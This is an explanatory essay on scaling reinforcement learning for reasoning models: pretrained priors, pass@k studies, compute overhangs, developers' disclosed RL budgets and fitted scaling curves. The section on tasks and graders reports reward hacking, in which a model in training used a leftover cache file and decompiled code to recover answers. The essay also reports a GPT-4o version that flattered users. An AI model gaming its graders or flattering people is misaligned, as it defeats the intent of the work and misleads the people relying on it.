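A network with random weights would do far worse. If it chose at random among 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular three-token answer once in 10¹⁵ attempts on average. Unlike self-play in Go, practice with language therefore needs a better starting point than random weights.

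Jason Wei, one of the researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting, describes the same division of labour in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. He writes that imitation is useful for getting the success rate above zero, but after that a model should learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of people. In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao divides reinforcement learning into an algorithm, an environment and priors, and notes that researchers long concentrated on the algorithm. He includes large-scale language pretraining in what he calls the working recipe. On this view, better versions of Q-learning could not have made up for missing priors, which the field acquired largely as a by-product of teaching models to predict text.

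The pretrained prior therefore fits the definition of an overhang. Developers had spent years making models better at imitation, which gradually raised the success rate on hard problems from practically zero to a few per cent. Once the rate was high enough, a cheap new stage of training could use all of that earlier work at once. DeepSeek similarly concludes that pretrained models already have great potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can unlock it.

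DeepSeek's early failures support this account. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights never improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. Reinforcement learning began to work only when the team moved to models with 32 billion weights or more.

However, a large model was not strictly required. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that the electronics company Xiaomi later reached 56.4% on AIME 2024 by applying reinforcement learning to its own 7-billion-weight model. A good prior is necessary, but the result also depends on the training method. DeepSeek's method brought Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-weight model, to 47.0%, while a later method called VAPO brought the same starting model to 60.4%.

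Some of the web pages used to pretrain R1-Zero contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data. R1-Zero may therefore have started with reasoning habits that those models had already developed. To check whether this mattered, DeepSeek ran the same kind of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. Reinforcement learning thus helps even without examples from earlier reasoning models, though this small model ended up far below R1-Zero.

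### Whether practice creates new abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, the gains are limited by what the model learned in pretraining, but they could continue much further if it creates new abilities. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, which gives the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after reinforcement learning.

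Average scores and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its average score is 5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it would almost certainly solve all 100. Suppose that after reinforcement learning it solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its average score rises to 54%, but even with 256 attempts at each problem it solves only 60. The trained model is much more useful, although it can solve a narrower range of problems.

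*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the average score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. On the AIME, a pretrained model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could solve.

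A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model had solved 25 very difficult ones, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

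The team also measured how likely the pretrained model was to give the trained model's answers, and found that they looked like answers it would often give. That test covered only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@k results. The largest models in the main experiments had 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size. The team left open whether much longer training could change the result.

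*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), by contrast, concludes that this kind of training is "not merely reranking, but rather a genuine enhancement". Yue and colleagues did much of their mathematics testing on models released by that project, so the two groups drew opposite conclusions from closely related evidence.

In response, ProRL (2025) reported that prolonged training does widen the range of problems a model can solve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProRL found the biggest gains where the pretrained model had solved few problems. It also cites Wen and colleagues (2026), who found that pass@k comparisons can change when researchers grade the reasoning as well as the final answer.

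Claims of improvement in small models need particular care. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other teams had made by training a small version of R1 further with reinforcement learning. Most were not meaningfully better than the model they started from. The retest could not reproduce the gains of 10–15% that one team had reported.

### Rare strategies and new ones

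Cheng and colleagues repeated the pass@k comparison with two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, which they trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result, as in the study by Yue and colleagues, was a higher score with one attempt but a lower one with 1,024. There were clear exceptions. On BoxNet, a task that Qwen's pretrained model rarely solved, mathematics training raised the model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. On problems from a 2025 competition, one model's range widened and the other's narrowed, although both had trained on the same data.

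The team also compared the strategies Qwen used on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the pretrained model never used in its 16 attempts at that question. On one programming question, the pretrained model always compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is usually much faster.

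This does not prove that training created those strategies. A strategy that the pretrained model uses in 2% of attempts has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Wider coverage does not prove it either. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 64%, even though the model could always have found the solution. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can either widen or narrow its measured range. Their proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it shows that the results can be explained without new ones but does not rule out that some appeared.

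The same model helps explain why practice in one subject sometimes harms performance in another. Suppose that a language model uses strategy A in 10% of its attempts at a puzzle, B in 30% and C in 60%, and that training on mathematics favours A and B. In the idealised case, C disappears and the other two keep their relative shares, so A rises to 25% and B to 75%. The success rate on the puzzle then rises from 10% to 25% if only A works, but falls from 60% to zero if only C works.

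In the experiments, mathematics training always improved mathematics, but its effects on other tasks were hard to predict, and Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on many of them. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not every other skill. Training Gemma to imitate another model's solutions lowered its scores on every test outside mathematics. Practice seems to do less damage than imitation at this stage, but a sudden gain in mathematics would not necessarily bring a similar gain in law or engineering.

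### How large a jump the prior allows

Making a model more reliable can be a large advance in itself. A correct answer somewhere among 64 attempts is of little use if you cannot tell which one it is. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Reinforcement learning uses an automatic checker during training so that the finished model can often give the right answer on the first try without a checker.

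If reinforcement learning only makes a pretrained model achieve its best results more reliably, the possible jump is roughly the gap between the model's usual and best attempts. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and each left a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the trained model's single-attempt score and the pretrained model's score with 256 attempts. R1-Zero's eight days of training suggest that a developer with a good method could close such a gap quickly. Progress would then slow to the pace of improvements in pretraining.

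The limit is looser for long tasks, because small improvements in the reliability of each step multiply. If the pretrained model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter tasks raises the success rate per step to 90%, it completes the long task 12% of the time. The model can then do a task it almost never completed before, without having learned any new kind of step. This calculation assumes that steps are independent, which real steps are not, and a model that can notice its mistakes may do better still.

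A success rate of 12% is also high enough for further reinforcement learning on the long task itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering training problems by difficulty can take a model beyond its pretrained version. If that works repeatedly, the original prior determines only where practice starts, as in AlphaZero's self-play. Progress could then continue for as long as developers had compute and suitable problems, and the larger the overhang of chips, the larger the jump would be. The pass@k studies do not rule this out, because most of them trained small models for a short time on a fixed set of problems.

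For now, imitation is still the clearest way to widen the range of problems a small model can solve. DeepSeek used its reasoning models to produce about 600,000 worked solutions, added about 200,000 other examples, and trained smaller models to copy them. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME after this training, compared with 47.0% after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that a smaller model trained on the same material beat its pretrained version at every number of attempts they tested. DeepSeek estimates that the computing needed to create such training examples costs about $10,000, so once one developer has made a jump through reinforcement learning, others can copy much of it cheaply if they have access to the model's written reasoning.

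## OpenAI's o1 and o3: turning pretraining compute to reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took little compute because there was so little of it. OpenAI was in a similar position when it introduced o1 in September 2024. Its new reinforcement learning method used only a small part of the compute it had spent years building up for pretraining, so OpenAI could increase reinforcement learning many times over before it needed many more chips.

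### How little reinforcement learning the first models used

According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to its existing model GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say how much compute this took. But when it launched o3, about four months after the full version of o1, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, in which o3 had used ten times as much compute as o1.

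In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), Josh You of Epoch AI argues that the chart almost certainly counts only reinforcement learning compute. The first version of o1 on the chart used about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25%. If the chart included pretraining, a model with that little compute would probably have been very bad at competition mathematics.

For absolute numbers, You had to rely on other companies' models. He used an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost about $1 million, roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining. That now looks too high. R1-Zero's $202,000 run amounted to 101,000 chip-hours at $2 each. Pretraining took 2,664,000 chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so R1-Zero's share was about 3.8%. (R1 had its own reinforcement learning, so the two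 figures don't cover exactly the same work.)

Other reasoning models used even less. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra spent 140,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its original base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01%. These two are a poor guide to o1, because both had first learned to imitate reasoning written by other reasoning models.

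The scaling of reinforcement learning was still at an early stage in January 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month in an essay quoted by You that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were already working to raise that to hundreds of millions and billions. Even for o3, reinforcement learning was still a small fraction of the total training cost, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

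### How fast a small share can grow

Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, then multiplies its reinforcement learning compute by ten every four months, roughly the pace from o1 to o3. After eight months, reinforcement learning also uses 100 units. That is a hundredfold increase, but total compute has only about doubled, from 101 units to 200.

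The compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so developers would normally double it in six months. If reinforcement learning compute had grown at that pace, the same hundredfold increase would have taken 3.3 years (log 100 ÷ log 4).

In practice, pretraining keeps growing as well. If it also grows fourfold a year, it reaches 252 units after eight months, and reinforcement learning doesn't catch up until month ten. The share at the start determines how much ordinary growth the developer can skip:

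**years skipped = log(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ log 4**

| Starting share of pretraining compute | Time to catch up | Ordinary growth skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 months | 1.2 years |
| 3.8% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 1% | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.1% | 15 months | 5.0 years |

These are years of growth in compute, and how much they improve capability depends on the gain from each tenfold increase. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as total compute, unless the developer cuts pretraining. Even cutting pretraining to nothing would only double the compute available for reinforcement learning, the same increase as six months of ordinary growth.

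You's forecast follows the same reasoning. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations, and he thought reinforcement learning compute was probably less than three orders of magnitude behind. If it kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the frontier by about 2026, and its growth would then slow to fourfold a year. The forecast doesn't depend much on the R1 estimate. If the true figure was a fifth of what he assumed, reinforcement learning would catch up only three and a half months later.

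The assumed growth rate is a bigger weakness, since it came from a single step between two OpenAI models. Josh You also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems, or might have to spend far more on experiments than on the final training run. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord agrees that the early increases were possible only because developers started from a very low base, and he expects further increases to become impractical soon.

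### What developers have disclosed since

The first test came within two months, in July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 and claimed to have run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 graphics chips. The launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), says the run used over ten times more compute than before. DeepSeek and the coding company Cursor later published figures for their own models. Some of these figures cover all post-training (everything after pretraining), which includes some imitation as well as reinforcement learning.

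| Model | Released | What the figure covers | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | All post-training | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 3.8% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Reinforcement learning | "Pretraining scale" (company claim) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | All post-training | Over 10% (company claim) |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | February 2026 | All post-training | Over 100% (company claim) |

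If xAI's claim is accurate, one company reached parity even earlier than You expected. But "pretraining scale" could refer to the number of chips instead of the total compute. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement learning as Grok 3. If both claims are right, and "pretraining scale" means equal compute, Grok 3's reinforcement learning compute was already about 10% of its pretraining compute. According to R&D World, an xAI co-founder also said the cluster allowed ten times more reinforcement learning than any rival model had received. He is unlikely to have known that, because most rivals kept their figures secret.

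Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million chip-hours in total and cost $490 million. This estimate cannot confirm xAI's claim, because it relies on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up its training. If half of the chip-hours went to reinforcement learning, that would be about 1,200 times as many as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used.

DeepSeek scaled up much more slowly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. R1-Zero's share had been 3.8% eleven months earlier, so the increase may have been less than threefold, although "more than 10%" could also mean a larger one. Tenfold growth every four months would have meant an increase of more than 500-fold over the same period. The paper also lists insufficient post-training compute as one of the main weaknesses of open models.

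Cursor increased its reinforcement learning faster. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes 20 times more reinforcement learning than for Composer 1, released a few months earlier, on the same pretrained model. Composer 1.5's post-training used more compute than that model's pretraining. If nearly all of the post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, Composer 1's reinforcement learning used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

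You's forecast was about the largest training runs, however, and those are harder to match than a model's own pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A tenth of that is 0.3% of 10²⁶, the scale that Grok 3 had passed before You wrote. Cursor's next two models after Composer 1.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. If Composer 1.5 also started from an open model, its pretraining probably used far less compute than the largest runs too.

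If xAI's claim holds up, You was right that reinforcement learning could catch up within about a year. Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 also support the growth rate he assumed, since both companies reported an increase of at least tenfold within months. But of these models, only Grok 4 bears directly on the frontier, and no outsider has checked xAI's claims. DeepSeek's figures show that not every developer scaled up reinforcement learning in the same way.

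### What carries over from pretraining

Graphics chips can run a model as well as train it, so developers could use the same chips and data centres for reinforcement learning. They could also reuse the fast software they had written to run models for customers. Reinforcement learning is in some ways easier to fit into existing data centres than pretraining, which can require tens of thousands of chips in one place. Patel and AJ point out that developers can generate rollouts in several data centres and send the results to another for training. Patel and AJ also report that at least one laboratory was generating training data almost for free, using chips that would otherwise stand idle when few customers were online.

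Reinforcement learning also builds on the pretrained model, as it did for R1-Zero. Cursor found that lowering the loss in pretraining improved the model's performance after reinforcement learning, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Spending on pretraining therefore remains useful after a developer has shifted much of its compute to reinforcement learning.

### Slow attempts and idle chips

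A transformer can read a whole text at once in pretraining, but during a reinforcement learning rollout it has to write each token before it can start on the next, which leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips do useful work at 15–35% of their maximum rate in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip does half as much useful arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so a company that divided its chip-hours equally between the two stages would do twice as much useful arithmetic in pretraining.

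R1-Zero's figures support the same conclusion. Its 101,000 chip-hours produced at most 211 billion tokens, while pretraining processed a trillion tokens in 180,000 chip-hours. Each token of practice therefore took at least 2.7 times as much chip time as a token of pretraining. The true ratio was probably much higher, because most attempts were far shorter than the maximum length. Part of the difference comes from extra arithmetic, since the model has to write each token and then learn from it.

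Long tasks create a delay that more chips cannot remove. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, mentions rollouts, or attempts at a task, of hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt of 300,000 tokens takes 100 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for software tests to finish. A company with more chips can run more attempts at once, but each one takes just as long. If training waited for such an attempt before every update, a thousand updates would take about ten weeks.

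Meanwhile, the chips that finished their attempts early sit idle. Developers can reduce the waiting by training on attempts that a slightly older version of the model generated, but this can make training unstable. DeepSeek-V3.2's training program therefore excluded failed attempts if the current model had drifted too far from the version that generated them.

Interruptions are another problem, because chips fail and more urgent jobs can take priority. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that restarting interrupted attempts from the beginning would distort training. If an attempt has a 10% chance of interruption for every 10,000 tokens, an attempt of 10,000 tokens finishes without interruption 90% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens only 35% of the time. Short attempts would be overrepresented, and the model would learn to write shorter answers. DeepSeek's system instead records every token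 as the model writes it, so an interrupted attempt can continue from the same place.

### Tasks and graders

To use pretraining hardware for reinforcement learning, developers also needed environments, which are settings where a model acts and gets feedback, such as a copy of a software project with its tests. Environments usually run on ordinary processors, so developers need separate servers for them. DeepSeek built a system that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once, and generated more than 1,800 different environments and 85,000 prompts to train V3.2.

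Even a small set of training tasks can be hard to assemble. Patel and AJ note that the Chinese company Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for one stage of training its Qwen3 model. But each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still being solvable. Finding such questions takes a lot of filtering, and laboratories also hired people with doctorates to write them. A later stage covered more than 20 fields and probably needed many more examples.

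Tasks also become less useful as the model improves, because it learns as little from a question it always gets right as from one it always gets wrong. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems during the run, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones. In one method, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests then grade the result. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many of these generated tasks as Composer 2, which had come out two months earlier.

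Graders can fail in ways that more compute makes worse. In one of Cursor's tasks, the model used a leftover cache file to work out how the deleted code began. In another, it converted compiled code back into readable form to recover what it was supposed to write. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing the intended work. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring, but undetected ones would have taught the model to search for leftovers.

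Much valuable work can't be checked automatically, so developers increasingly have a language model grade it against a list of criteria. DeepSeek-V4 grades its own attempts this way, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time, using only a small set of human ratings. Grading by a model lets developers use compute to train on more kinds of work, but the training can only be as good as the judge. Patel and AJ say a version of GPT-4o flattered people too much partly because OpenAI used reinforcement learning on users' preferences.

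### What set the pace in 2025 and 2026

In the first half of 2025, chips were probably not the main limit on reinforcement learning at the richest companies. In June, Patel and AJ wrote that laboratories still spent little on it compared with pretraining, even though billions of dollars were available. They said the main obstacles were designing reliable rewards and environments and building the systems to run them. This fits the Grok 4 announcement, in which xAI says it expanded its checkable training data from mostly mathematics and code to many more fields, and used new infrastructure and algorithms to make its training six times more efficient.

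DeepSeek's pace may have depended more on chips, because American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy. Patel and AJ expected the controls to matter more as reinforcement learning grew, since fewer chips mean fewer rollouts and slower experiments.

By 2026, keeping coding tasks difficult and preventing the model from cheating seemed harder than generating large numbers of tasks, which Cursor had increased 25-fold in two months. Longer attempts also made it harder to tell which of hundreds of actions had caused a success or a failure. Outside coding and mathematics, the main limit was probably still the lack of trustworthy graders. These conclusions rely heavily on what DeepSeek and Cursor chose to publish, and a company with a different product might have found other things harder.

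Once a company has reached parity, reinforcement learning has absorbed the spare capacity, and another large increase requires more total compute. You's forecast would therefore lead us to expect larger training runs. Cursor announced one in May 2026, saying that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI), using ten times more total compute.

### Whether the overhang was hidden and how much remains

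This overhang was hidden only briefly, if at all. Outsiders knew that the leading companies had huge numbers of chips and strong pretrained models, but not that reinforcement learning would work so well on those models. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, so it may have had a year's head start. But when it launched o1, it published a chart of the model's scores rising with training compute, and Amodei described the opportunity in public four months later. The vision researchers of 2012, by contrast, had mostly dismissed the method that was about to overtake theirs.

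Developers also used up the spare compute in steps. Ten months passed between the first release of o1 and xAI's claim to have run reinforcement learning at pretraining scale, and several models came out in between. The improvements came quickly, but rivals had time to respond to each one. Compute for reinforcement learning still grew far faster than usual, so the gradual releases don't rule out a jump in capability.

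How much more compute a developer can move from pretraining to reinforcement learning depends on the company. One that already uses as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining can at most double its reinforcement learning by giving up pretraining, and its next model would then lack the prior that makes practice work. DeepSeek disclosed only that reinforcement learning's share for V3.2 was more than 10%, so it had room for less than another tenfold increase. That increase would be worth at most 1.7 years of ordinary growth, if DeepSeek had enough chips and tasks. These figures don't show how much room OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has.

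A developer might also draw compute for reinforcement learning from outside its final training runs, which Epoch AI finds account for only a minority of spending on research and development. But most of that other compute is already in use, so the developer would have to give up other work, such as the experiments that improve the method.

If a different way of learning from experience needed its own kind of training and started at 1% of pretraining compute, developers could again skip 3.3 years of ordinary compute growth by moving compute to it from pretraining. They would have far more compute to move than OpenAI had in 2024. How quickly they could move it would depend on whether people still had to build the new method's tasks and graders.

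## How much reasoning models gain from more reinforcement-learning compute

How much progress a developer makes by skipping 3.3 years of compute growth depends on how much a model improves with each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Researchers have tried to measure this by fitting curves to training runs. The curves are mostly smooth, but only some of them imply a ceiling on the gains. Researchers have also tested them only on two- or threefold increases in compute, far short of the hundredfold increases that an overhang makes possible.

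### Two formulas for one training run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a model's progress with an S-shaped curve:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)**

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far, in chip-hours. R is the share of attempts at test problems that the model gets right, and R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning starts. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

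The simpler alternative is log-linear:

**R = R₀ + b × ln(C ÷ C₀)**

Here C₀ is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score, and b is the slope. The line rises by 2.3b for each tenfold increase in compute, with no upper limit.

Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to a reinforcement-learning run that trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-weight model, on mathematics and programming problems. The model scored 14.3% on AIME 2024 at the start of the run. The best-fitting S-curve had a ceiling of 46.6%, with M at 830 chip-hours and B at 1.56. The best-fitting line had b at 9.52 percentage points and C₀ at 160 chip-hours.

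At 1,000 chip-hours, M ÷ C is 0.83, and 0.83 to the power of 1.56 is 0.75. The model has therefore made 1 ÷ 1.75, or 57%, of a possible gain of 32.3 points, which puts it at 32.8%. The line gives 14.3 + 9.52 × ln(6.25), or 31.7%. The same calculation at higher levels of compute gives:

| Chip-hours | S-curve | Line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| 4,000 | 44.0% | 44.9% |
| 8,000 | 45.7% | 51.5% |
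| 40,000 | 46.5% | 66.9% |

Judging by the published coefficients, the team fitted the curves to roughly the first 5,000 chip-hours. Within that range the two formulas are almost impossible to tell apart, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Beyond it, their predictions soon differ widely. The straight line must eventually fail, since it would pass 100% at about 1.3 million chip-hours.

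Cheng and colleagues tested which formula predicts better by continuing this run and a mathematics-only run to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. The mixed run flattened out on AIME, as the S-curve predicted, while the mathematics run stayed closer to the line. In both runs, predictions held up well for mathematics tests and for the average of all the tests, but were less reliable for programming and planning.

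The fits can also fail to identify a ceiling. For the mathematics run's score on a programming test, the best S-curve had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million chip-hours, which mostly means that the data did not show where the curve would bend. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating fitted ceilings as long-run limits. They derive both formulas from their model of how training shifts a language model between strategies, but only as approximations over a limited range, so their theory does not support distant forecasts either.

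### What changes the ceiling and what changes the speed

Khatri's team, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 chip-hours. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights that had already learned to imitate worked solutions. It practised repeatedly on a set of about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the team tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, about as many as R1-Zero's, but used newer chips and a far smaller model.

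The team usually left the first 1,500 chip-hours out of the fit. Scores rise rapidly and almost linearly during roughly the first pass through the problems, then settle into the S-curve. Less stable recipes can also stall or fluctuate early on. For the longest run, the fitted ceiling was 64.5% with or without the early data. The choice of formula mattered much more. A power law, the kind of curve researchers use for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem.

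Several changes to the recipe raised the fitted ceiling by more than the margin of error, which was about two points:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Longer answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 61% | 64.5% |
| Batches almost three times as large | 61% | 64.5% |
| A much larger model | 61% | 71% |

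The first row is a fix for rounding errors. Developers use one program to generate attempts and another to train on them, and rounding makes the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so even small errors harm it significantly. Fixing them raised the ceiling by nine points without a new learning method.

Other choices, such as how to scale the rewards within a batch and whether to penalise long answers, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. The paper is inconsistent about some others. Its abstract lists problem selection among the choices that affect only speed, but in one experiment the ceiling was higher when the team dropped problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. The abstract also lists the method for running generation and training in parallel as affecting only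 speed, while an appendix describes it as one of the few choices that move the ceiling.

Part of the explanation may be that these effects overlap. The team combined its best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then undid them one at a time. Undoing each one barely changed the ceiling, and most of the differences were in speed. Even the rounding fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model with the other choices in place, although it still helped the larger model.

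A training recipe also has to stay stable long enough to reach its ceiling. The team's version of DeepSeek's method became unstable after 6,000 chip-hours, and its own starting recipe after about 3,500. Instability tended to occur when more than a tenth of the model's answers were cut off at the length limit. A company that multiplied its compute by a hundred without first fixing such problems might gain nothing from the increase.

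### How well the S-curve predicted longer runs

The main test of the curve was the longest run. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later scores followed it closely. This was a good test of whether the ceiling was real, but a weak test of whether the curve can predict large gains, because little gain was left to predict. With the published coefficients (M of 10,909 and B of 1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 chip-hours and was expected to reach 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run could add at most about three percentage points to the score.

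Extrapolating from 16,000 to 45,000 chip-hours for a larger model was a slightly harder test, but that model was also about 90% of the way to its ceiling at 16,000.

The same coefficients imply that most of the gain comes from a narrow range of compute. A tenfold increase, from about a third of M to about three times M, takes the model from 12% of its total gain to 88%. The next tenfold increase adds another 12%, and the one after that adds almost nothing. If a company started near the bottom of such a curve with plenty of spare chips, it could get most of the gain in a single scale-up. It would then need a better recipe, a bigger model or new problems to improve much further.

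### Larger models gain more from each tenfold increase

The size of the model matters for the slope as well as the ceiling. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights on 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted a power law to the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, L:

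**log L = −k × log C + E**

**k = K ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)**

C is again compute, now measured in arithmetic operations, and E is a constant that sets the starting level for each model size. The slope k grows with the number of weights, N, but never exceeds K. N₀ is the number of weights at which k is half of K.

In the version fitted to models of up to 32 billion weights, K is 0.152 and N₀ is about 17 billion. That gives a slope of 0.044 for a 7-billion-weight model and 0.122 for a 72-billion-weight model, so a tenfold increase in compute removes about 10% of the smaller model's errors and 25% of the larger one's. At the end of training, the two models got 34% and 61% of the problems right. If the trend continued, ten times more compute would take them to about 40% and 70%. Even an infinitely large model would lose only 30% of its errors per tenfold increase.

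On this account, a better pretrained model gains more from reinforcement learning, so pretraining compute and reinforcement-learning compute are partly complements. But the advantage of size was already fading at the top of the range. With small amounts of compute, the 32-billion-weight model did better than the 72-billion-weight one because each training step used less compute, so it could take more steps.

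Tan and colleagues also found that developers who are short of tasks can reuse them. For the same total amount of training, repeating each problem up to 25 times worked about as well as using new ones, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting. Training on mathematics barely improved performance in programming or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

This power law has no ceiling short of a perfect score, which seems to contradict Khatri and colleagues. But Tan's team reports in an appendix that an S-shaped formula with a floor on errors also fits its data well. The team's largest experiments used on the order of 10²⁰ operations, about a millionth of the compute in the largest AI training runs, and limited answers to 4,096 tokens. They are too small for us to tell where frontier models would level off.

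### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

For frontier models the public evidence is a handful of company charts. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used them to argue that reinforcement learning gets much less out of extra compute than letting a finished model think for longer does. (Compute spent on running a finished model is called inference compute.)

His main source is a pair of graphs from the launch of o1, which plot its AIME accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute and inference compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. About a hundred times more inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. About a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, a slope around half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, compared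 with 100 times more inference.

OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this rule fairly well, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute that runs through both o1 and o3. Ord also compared the two finished models at different answer lengths and found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning. This also agrees with the rule, since a threefold increase is about half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

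The figure of 10,000 is a round one. Taken literally, the o1 graph implies about 4,300 and the o3 chart about 7,400.

Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each new model took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching the gain from one such step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, which by Ord's rule corresponds to a million times more reinforcement-learning compute. This conversion is much less certain than the slopes, because one of the estimates comes from Andy Jones's experiments with the board game Hex.

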